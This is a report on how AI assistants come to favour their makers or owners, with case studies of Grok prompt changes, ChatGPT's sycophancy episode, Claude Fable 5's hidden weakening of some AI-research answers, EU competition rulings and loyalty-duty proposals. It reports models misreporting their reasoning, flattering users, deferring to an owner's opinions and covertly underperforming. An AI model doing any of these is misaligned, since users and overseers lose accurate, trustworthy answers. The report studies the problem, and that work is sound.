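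### Where the slants come from

Finke and Casper consider three explanations for partiality, and more than one may be true. A company may have deliberately trained or instructed its model to protect the company's reputation. Partiality may be a by-product of other choices, such as training on text written by employees, who may speak well of their employer. Or the model may have developed a tendency to protect its maker without being directly trained to, perhaps because it has information about which company made it.

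*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides the best evidence about when a political slant enters a model. It compared seven small open-weight models before and after post-training, the later stage in which a company teaches a model how to answer people. It described disputes between pairs of countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, although its training text was mainly Chinese. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

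Six of the seven models moved in the direction their maker's location would suggest. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese ones moved toward it. But chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Models not yet trained to answer questions may also have leanings that this kind of test misses. Bladon and Bent's evidence is therefore strong for Qwen but only suggestive for the industry.

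Even for Qwen, the result shows when the slant became visible but not why. Post-training includes written rules, example answers and human ratings, and any of these could favour China without an executive asking for it. Timoneda points out that Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese model's slant may reflect the state's purposes more than the company's.

The word-association experiments support the identity explanation for partiality toward the maker, since the preference followed whatever name the researchers assigned. If it had come from flattering text about OpenAI, GPT-4o should have kept preferring OpenAI's model after the researchers told it that it was Gemini. But the test used 2025 models and a task unlike real advice. Researchers could next repeat the news audit with false identities. If Claude became gentler on OpenAI when told it was ChatGPT,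 partiality would depend on identity. If it stayed gentler on Anthropic, the cause would more likely be something it had learned about Anthropic.

Another result from Betley and colleagues suggests that Claude's bias need not have been designed for commercial reasons. They asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Claude models often adjusted their estimates so that the cause got the money, while saying that they were being accurate, even though Anthropic gained nothing from it. If Claude's preferences affect its answers in general, a preference for Anthropic would too, even if nobody trained the model to protect the company. The result does not explain where the preference for Anthropic came from.

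Researchers could learn more by running the news audit on a model at successive stages of its training, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues propose for political slant. A company could also retrain a model without its employees' writing and see whether the partiality shrank. Deliberate design would be more plausible if the model protected the company most on the stories that threatened it most, or if the partiality appeared soon after an executive complained about an answer.

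None of these tests alone could establish intent, because a model trained to protect its maker may give the same answers as one that does so by accident. To tell them apart, investigators would need the instructions given to the people who rate answers, the training data, and the history of the system prompt. Companies keep most of these records private, though in a few cases someone has published the instructions or a company has admitted to a change.

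## Case reports: when owners or governments changed what an assistant says

xAI has done both with Grok. It blamed employees for two changes to the chatbot's instructions in 2025, and after the second it began to publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also explained changes that they later reversed.

| Date | What changed | How outsiders found out | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An instruction told Grok to ignore some criticism of Musk and Trump | Users read the instruction | About a week at most |
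| April 2025 | ChatGPT began to flatter its users much more | Users noticed the flattery | About five days |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Users saw the replies on X | About a day |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own | Users saw the searches | Less than a week |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help with some AI research | Readers found a passage in a 319-page document | Anthropic promised to end the secrecy after a day |

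### Grok and its owner

The February instruction told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" added it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. If his account is accurate, one employee could change what Grok told everyone about the company's owner, and xAI's checks didn't stop it.

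xAI may have kept influencing what Grok said about the two men after the line was removed. When Fortune asked Grok the question on about 24 February, it still replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by April, tests found Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of them, although xAI said the instructions hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI used some other control, such as further training. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so this evidence is only suggestive. But the case shows a limit of publishing a system prompt, since readers can't see changes to the model itself.

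The second episode began at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when an employee changed Grok's instructions again. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the words "is this true?" and got a reply about violence against white farmers in South Africa. Other people got similar replies to questions about baseball and video games. Musk had often made the same claims. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", broke company policy and bypassed its review process. Its statement does not connect Musk to the change.

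Golbeck thought somebody had written the response into Grok and made a mistake that made it come up far more often than intended. If she is right, a more careful employee could have changed only the answers to questions about South Africa, and most users would have seen nothing odd.

The change may also have affected Grok's answers on other subjects. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" had unintentionally affected its answers on this topic, though xAI did not confirm this at the time.

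xAI promised to publish every change to Grok's prompt, tighten its reviews and monitor answers around the clock. Publication made the next change easier to trace. In early July xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported. The instruction added that there was no need to tell the user this, according to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. This time xAI did not blame a rogue employee. Musk had announced beforehand that Grok had improved and that users would notice.

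Within days of the update, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". It also endorsed a version of the myth of Jewish control of Hollywood, which it had criticised before the update. The new line about the media may not have been the cause, because xAI could have changed other things privately. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes an expert who said that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. An owner can therefore change an assistant's answers in minutes without being able to predict what it will say.

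xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving one. The programmer Simon Willison paid $22.50 for an account and reproduced this on his first attempt, according to Willison (2025), in *Grok*. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject.

xAI's model apparently looked up what the company or Musk had said without being told to. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it searched for their statements to "align itself with the company". This resembles the word-association experiments, in which a model's preference followed whatever name the researchers gave it. An owner who publishes strong opinions may therefore influence an assistant without instructing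 anyone.

xAI responded with another instruction, telling Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that a fix to the model itself was in the works, The Decoder reported. Neumann and colleagues note that companies often use changes to the prompt as quick repairs of this kind.

By March 2026 xAI was openly advertising Grok's politics. Musk praised Grok 4.20 for answering "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, and a spokesperson called it the only "non-woke" AI, according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. The screenshots are weak evidence of how Grok usually answers, because Musk chose which ones to share and the questions demanded a yes or no, but they do show that its owner cares about its political answers. Users who know this can allow for it, which users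 who hadn't seen the February instruction could not do.

### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI's case is different because no one seems to have wanted the result. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

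OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers with several reward signals, and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, honesty wins:

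0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 for the honest answer, and

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 for the flattering one.

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores become 6.8 and 7.2, and training starts to favour flattery without anyone having to decide that ChatGPT should flatter people.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release checked for it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

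Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found that the decision was partly commercial. Four employees said that users given this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, a measure the company watched closely. The harm was unintended, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model was too eager to validate people and prolong conversations. OpenAI says return visits matter because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people also return because they are flattered.

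OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The obvious flattery had lasted about five days. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was sycophantic too, and OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at maths, science and coding. This milder flattery continued until August, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as a less flattering default.

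The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. It's unclear from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and some of the conversations began before the April update. But some of the people at risk kept coming back, so a count of return visits could make a harmful conversation look like a success.

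The commercial pressure continued after the repair. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### A hidden limit on Claude

The best-documented episode of 2026 concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. When the system detected a request for help with developing advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, it deliberately gave a weaker answer and didn't tell the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the system card, the long safety document released with a new model. Without that disclosure, an affected researcher would have seen only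 a mediocre answer.

After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and said that such requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests (Willison quotes the statement). This is a real advantage of secrecy, and Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false alarms. But under the hidden version, someone wrongly flagged could not complain, because they wouldn't have known.

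The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was that recent models can speed up AI development, and that it didn't want to help the developers most willing to break its terms of service, which already ban using Claude to build competing models. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for this work while hindering everyone else. The restriction would serve both safety and Anthropic's market position, so it is little evidence of which mattered more to the company. It is also in tension with the promise in Claude's constitution not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users.

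### The US government as a customer

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, "truth-seeking" means putting factual accuracy first and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of an ideology.

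The order binds agencies and affects AI companies through their government contracts, but it doesn't regulate the assistants those companies offer to the public. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office lets agencies end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation, though it exempts national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Suppliers that build on another company's model may also have to show the government the filters they add and their system prompts, which ordinary users usually can't see.

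The meaning of neutrality remains disputed. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, dropped the list of principles from its terms, which became mandatory on 19 October 2026. Those terms ask for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, but let the government check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told FedScoop that she didn't know what that phrase meant (*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Vague wording gives officials more discretion to decide which answers violate the terms.

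There is no good evidence yet that the order has changed any assistant's answers, and its contract terms are very new. A company could comply by giving federal customers a separate system prompt, or by training one model to satisfy the government and selling it to everybody. In the second case, the order would indirectly affect the public.

The threat of losing federal business is credible. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the administration told agencies to stop using Claude during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, and that the General Services Administration ended its agreement with the company. The dispute was about what the government could do with Claude rather than Claude's politics, but other suppliers could see that Anthropic lost federal business by refusing the government.

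### China's rules and their reach

China regulates public assistants directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content such as calls to subvert state power. The measures apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China, but not to those that only develop or use a model internally. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register the algorithm.

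Chinese chatbots asked about Chinese politics either stop answering or repeat the Communist Party's position, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hospodářské noviny's *Do amerických AI modelů proniká čínská cenzura*. The rules would lead one to expect this, as well as the slant toward China that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen after post-training. Because Qwen is open-weight, a foreign company that builds an assistant on it may inherit the slant even though the Measures don't bind that company.

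Restrictive governments may influence American models without giving their makers orders. Meta's Oversight Board, a partly independent body, asked ten models for material such as protest pamphlets and satirical limericks. According to LiFO's *Νέα μελέτη δείχνει ότι τα μεγάλα AI μοντέλα δυσκολεύονται να κριτικάρουν*, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political criticism and 14% of requests about more permissive countries. AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) reported that the requests came from a user in Australia, where such criticism is legal.

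The board could not determine the cause. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, suggested that companies had wanted to protect users in countries where criticising the head of state can lead to prison. That is a good reason to refuse a user in Bangkok, but users in Brisbane don't face that risk. Censored text in the training data may also contribute. Some of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4, were more than a year old when the board published, so newer ones may behave differently.

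### The changes nobody discovers

In all five company episodes, people used the same phones and apps before and after the answers changed. The changes came from new instructions, training or filters, which supports the claim that control over the model matters more than control over the device.

We can't tell from these cases how often companies make such changes, because we don't know what share outsiders discover. Five known episodes would imply about 25 in all if outsiders discover one change in five, and about 2,500 if they discover one in 500. The known cases are also probably the more conspicuous ones. Users forced OpenAI to withdraw its most flattering model within days, but the milder version stayed. Users would probably never report a bias as slight as most of those Finke and Casper measured.

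Three Grok episodes do not show that xAI interferes more than its competitors, because changes to Grok are easier to notice. Grok answers many people publicly on X, where strangers can compare its replies, and xAI has published more of its instructions than most companies do. A personal agent gives its recommendations to one user in private, so a similar change to its instructions would be much harder to spot.

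## Competition rulings: who decides which assistant a phone or messaging app will run

In all of those cases a company changed its own assistant. The owner of a messaging app or a phone's software can also stop people from reaching a rival's assistant. Meta did this on WhatsApp in January 2026, and in June the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered it to let the rivals back in. In July the Commission told Google to open parts of its Android phone software that it had largely kept for its own assistant, Gemini.

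### The ban on WhatsApp

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. Meta meant it for customer service, but AI companies also used it to offer their assistants in WhatsApp chats. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke were on WhatsApp too.

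On 15 October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp from 15 January 2026. That would leave only Meta AI, which was already built into the app.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating that built-in assistant, according to *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. It widened the case to cover the ban and in December imposed interim measures, a temporary order that applies during an investigation. The order protected access for Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users, PPC Land reports in *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. Brazil's authority also secured an exemption. Kirkwood points out that national authorities in the EU face a lower legal threshold than the Commission, which must show a risk of "serious and irreparable" harm to competition.

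The Commission opened its own case on 4 December and warned Meta on 9 February 2026 that it might impose interim measures, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* (2026). On 4 March Meta let the rivals back in for a fee. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

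A small fee can work like a ban. Suppose a user exchanges 300 messages a month with an assistant, and Meta charges the assistant's operator one cent for each. The operator would pay Meta $36 a year for that user. OpenAI was earning about $1 per user per year from advertising in August 2026, so it would lose money on almost everyone who used its free service through WhatsApp. Meta could charge Meta AI the same fee without harming it, because Meta would be paying itself.

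On 9 June the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 2025, when access to WhatsApp was free. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it found that WhatsApp had been dominant among consumer messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023, and that Meta had abused that position by closing an interface it had built for other companies and previously opened to them. It also found that waiting for a final decision risked serious damage to a market in which newcomers could still challenge large firms.

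All three findings are provisional, since the Commission made them "at first sight" and has not yet decided the case. The order lasts until that decision or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The Commission had issued an interim order like this only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

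### Meta's defence and its appeal

Meta argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that paid access was real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published on 20 October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The first argument is stronger for some rivals than for others. OpenAI has its own app and more than a billion weekly users, so it would survive without WhatsApp, but a start-up whose assistant exists mainly as a contact in a messaging app might not. People use Meta AI most in WhatsApp, which suggests that the app is a good way to reach them. This doesn't show how much the business interface is worth to rivals, though, because Meta AI has a place in WhatsApp's own menus that no rival gets through that interface.

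Meta has emphasised in public that other businesses would be covering OpenAI's costs. A spokesperson gave the example of a small French bakery that pays to take croissant orders on WhatsApp, as PYMNTS reported. The company called the order "regulatory over-reach", according to The Irish Times (2026). The cost argument has some merit, because long conversations with an assistant may cost Meta more to handle than a few order confirmations, and a fee that covered the difference would be easy to defend. But the Commission ordered free access instead of setting a reasonable price. Ribera replied that Meta only had to return to what it had been doing by choice. She also said that half of the complainants were American companies, so the order doesn't simply protect European ones.

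The claim of urgency is open to question too. Ribera feared that the market could "tip", meaning that one firm would get too far ahead for rivals to catch up. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was ahead but its lead was shrinking, at least by counts that probably leave out most use of Meta AI inside WhatsApp. But the Commission was trying to prevent tipping before it happened.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May (2026), the law firm advising it. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order, but the court can. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended them within months and the Commission eventually withdrew them, according to *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* by the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe thinks the main case will depend on whether the interface is indispensable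 to rivals or merely attractive, and on whether losing it would eliminate effective competition. Both points are harder to prove than the provisional findings.

### What Google must open on Android

The Android decision of 16 July 2026 rests on a different law, the Digital Markets Act. It lists duties for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. One duty is interoperability, which here means letting rival assistants use the same phone functions as Google's own. The Commission only had to specify how Google must carry out this existing duty, without having to show that Google had abused a dominant position.

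About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. They could already install ChatGPT or Claude, but these assistants could do much less on the phone than Gemini. Unlike Gemini, which responds to "Hey Google", they could not wake when the user spoke their name with the screen off. Nor could they place the user's usual order in a food delivery app in the background. If the user's partner texted to ask for a flight number, they could not find it in the user's email and offer it without being asked, as Gemini could.

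The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists 11 functions that Google must open. Google may require an assistant to be certified before it can use five of them.

| Function | What it lets an assistant do | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Always-on wake word | Start when the user says its name | No |
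| Central access to apps' stored data | Search data that several apps keep on the phone | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions without being asked | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use the live microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps as a person would, in a separate virtual window | Yes |
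| System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or brightness | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use the AI models already on the phone, on equal terms | No |
| Its own on-device models | Install and run other models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is doing something else | No |

Google must provide all of this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and must share any improvement to these functions as soon as its own services get it. It has until 1 August 2027 to provide most of the list, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

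A second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines and with chatbots that search the web, from January 2027 and at a price set by a formula, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This could help a rival assistant find a cheaper flight as well as reach the user who wants one.

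Neither decision carries a fine. If Google failed to comply, the Commission would have to open a separate case.

### Security, and who checks the rivals

The main argument for keeping these functions closed is security. An assistant that can operate any app on a phone can operate the banking app, and one that reads incoming messages may follow instructions a criminal has hidden in them. The Digital Markets Act allows gatekeepers to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of their systems.

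The Commission relies partly on consent, since users must agree before an assistant gets any of the functions. Data protection law still applies. But consent does little to protect people from a malicious assistant if they approve requests by reflex.

Certification is meant to address that weakness. Google must publish its final criteria by 1 May 2027 and judge each application within four weeks. The criteria must be objective and apply equally to all applicants, and Google can't add commercial conditions. Both Google and independent bodies will be able to certify assistants.

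*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal analysis, criticises this part of the decision. The five restricted functions are close to the ones that matter most to a competitor, because they let an assistant see what the user is doing and act on it. Google approves the independent certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users, and the measures don't specify how strong that evidence must be.

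Some of the criteria are vague. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities", a requirement that has little obvious connection to security. It could exclude a small model that runs entirely on the user's phone, even though such a model might be safer in one respect because the user's data would stay on the device.

The analysis also finds the Commission inconsistent, because it wrote in an earlier decision about Apple that a gatekeeper cannot have discretion over which companies benefit from interoperability. Wolters Kluwer thinks it more likely that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. That seems reasonable, since a faulty agent, unlike faulty headphones, could transfer money. This risk justifies checking the assistants, but it doesn't justify letting their competitor do the checking.

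Outsiders will also find it harder to see whether Google is complying. The Commission's April draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, but the final decision requires this automatically only for the final report on each function. A rival that suspects unfair treatment will therefore have less to compare with its own experience. It would be useful for an independent body to assess Gemini against the criteria that Google writes for everyone else.

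### When the gatekeeper is a shop

These decisions bind Meta and Google, so they would not have helped Muse when Amazon blocked it in September. An assistant with access to every function on the phone can still fail to make a purchase because the shop blocks it.

The Android decision may weaken that refusal slightly. With structured integration, each app chooses which tasks to offer, and a shop's app can offer none. With screen automation, the assistant uses the app as a person would. The Commission's description mentions the user's consent but not the app developer's. An assistant might therefore place an order in a shop's app without the shop's cooperation, unless the shop detected and blocked it.

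A shop can have good reasons to refuse an agent. Amazon objected to how Muse handled customers' passwords, and a shop may also have to deal with returns and complaints when an agent orders the wrong thing. But a shop that sells advertising also has a commercial reason, because customers who send an agent don't look at the advertisements. As with Google's certification, an outsider can't tell from the refusal alone whether security or commercial interest mattered more.

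### The American ruling on defaults

The closest American equivalent comes from a case about search. In 2025 a US court that had found that Google abused its monopoly barred the company from making exclusive default contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and required it to share some data with rivals. Google therefore can't pay a phone maker to carry Gemini and no other assistant. The remedy is narrower than the EU's, because a rival assistant installed on the phone may still lack the functions that make an assistant useful.

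In a law-school blog post on the ruling, Srinivasan distinguishes control over which assistant answers first, which depends on the button or the wake word, from control over how the answer is built, including which sources it draws on and whether it favours the company's own products. The court dealt only with the first. Srinivasan thinks the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could use its existing powers to require assistants to name their sources and let users easily change which one a button opens. But the agency declined to impose a general duty of neutrality on Google's search results when it closed an investigation in 2013.

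The European decisions have the same limit. If Google complies fully, a user will be able to start any assistant by voice and have it book a flight, but the Android decision will not affect which flight it picks.

### ChatGPT becomes a regulated search engine

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies more directly to the answers assistants give. It regulates online services according to the risks they pose to the public. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the act, a category with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

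OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' mental health, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It must also undergo independent audits every year and set up a compliance team separate from the rest of its operations, Pinsent Masons notes.

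Two further duties could help outsiders detect steering. OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users in August, and it must now keep a public record of each one, showing its advertiser, targeting and reach. It must also give approved researchers data for studies of systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers at AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, are already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

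It's unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled this. The record of advertisements also won't show whether a model favours expensive flights because of its training, since there would be no advertisement to record.

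Enforcement may be slow. The Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million in May 2026, two years after designating it. On the same schedule, a first fine for OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028.

The designation does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, so the Digital Markets Act does not require it to open ChatGPT to competitors. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could become one, because the Act also covers search engines. Other companies would then ask for access to ChatGPT's users, as they do with Android's.

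### Device or owner?

Until the Android decision takes effect, two assistants with equally good models can differ greatly in what they can do on the same phone, because one of them belongs to the company that controls the phone's software. OpenAI, for example, cannot make ChatGPT respond to its name on a locked Android phone, however it trains the model. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, describes the access points in the Commission's April draft as determining whether an assistant can function effectively on Android. This is a problem for the claim that the builder of an assistant matters more than the device.

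But the obstacle on Android is mostly a decision, not a physical limit. The Commission requires wake words only on phones that already contain the necessary chip. Hardware played no part on WhatsApp, where people in most of Europe lost ChatGPT on 15 January because Meta had changed its terms. So the rulings support the claim only if "who" includes the owner of the platform as well as the builder of the assistant.

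Researchers should have a better test in August 2027. If Google opens the 11 functions only in the EU, they can compare how use of rival assistants changes there and in countries where the functions stay closed. A large rise in the EU alone would mean that lack of access to the phone had been holding rivals back. If little changed, people probably had other reasons for choosing Gemini, or had never wanted an assistant to do these things.

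### What more rivals would not fix

If all of this works, a user could choose among five assistants on WhatsApp and on the phone. But if all five earn a percentage of the fare, switching would not remove that incentive.

Competition for the default position could even make steering more common. Under the Android decision, phone makers may still choose a default assistant and charge for the position. At a 10% commission, an operator that recommends a $600 flight earns $60 from a user who books once a year, so it can pay a phone maker at most $60 a year for that user. An operator that steers half its users to a $1,350 flight earns an average of $97.50 per user and can bid up to $37.50 more. If the phone maker takes the highest bid, that operator's assistant becomes the default. A phone maker that cares about its reputation might refuse, but only if it knows about the steering.

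Opening the phone to more assistants also creates a privacy risk. Each assistant that a user allows to read the screen or listen through the microphone gives another company information it could misuse.

Still, an assistant that charges a subscription and takes no commission is unlikely to win an auction for the default, so it needs another way to reach people. Free access to WhatsApp and to Android's functions would let it compete without buying the default position. Its provider would then have to persuade users that its recommendations are worth paying for, which is difficult when users can't see what the free assistants leave out.

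## Remedies: what would make an assistant answer to its user

Having several assistants to choose from helps a user only if at least one of them has to put her interests first. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) compared the consumer terms of four of the best-known assistants, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, in April 2026. None of the terms included a duty of loyalty, which is a legal obligation to put the interests of the person served before one's own. Users bore most of the risk of relying on an answer, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change that.

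Greenwood considers this a commercial choice rather than a necessity. Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal protection for what their clients tell them. A company that builds a travel assistant on another developer's model could accept a similar duty in its own contract, even if the developer accepts none.

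Courts are unlikely to impose the duty on their own, so Congress or a regulator would have to create it. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that the common law of agency expects the person served to control the agent directly, and users have no such control over OpenAI or Meta.

### What American law requires now

State laws on frontier AI deal with safety rather than loyalty to users. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. A developer could comply with all three laws even if its assistant hid a cheaper flight from the user.

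State chatbot bills come closer, but most of the ones tracked in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* protect minors. The exception is a 2025 North Carolina bill, which the tracker labels "Duty of Loyalty". Colorado passed a broader AI law but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one about transparency.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". Its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing payments that could affect a recommendation's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should apply to agents in theory, but don't know whether the FTC will enforce them that way.

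The most direct federal proposal is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would give users the right to send an agent of their choice to large online platforms. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says these agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty. Warner published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It was before the Senate's commerce committee that month (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

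### A duty that governs decisions

A duty of loyalty applies to whoever controls an assistant's training, instructions, memory and source of revenue. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the duty would require. Lange starts from the observation that developers have wide discretion over things that matter to users, such as what an assistant remembers and when it disagrees with them, and that users increasingly rely on choices they can't inspect.

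These facts alone don't create the duty, because employers also have discretion over their employees' lives without owing them loyalty in this sense. Lange thinks the duty arises when a company undertakes to act for its users, and that it can do so through design. An assistant built to express concern for someone invites her to rely on it, regardless of the terms of service. In his view, a general-purpose assistant that someone uses for months and trusts with personal information already meets the test.

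A company could object that a friendly tone isn't a promise. Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid this dispute by basing the duty on the task. They propose that a company owe its user loyalty when its agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and only within the limits of that authority. That duty would cover booking a flight, but it might not cover months of conversation about a user's marriage, where Lange's version would apply.

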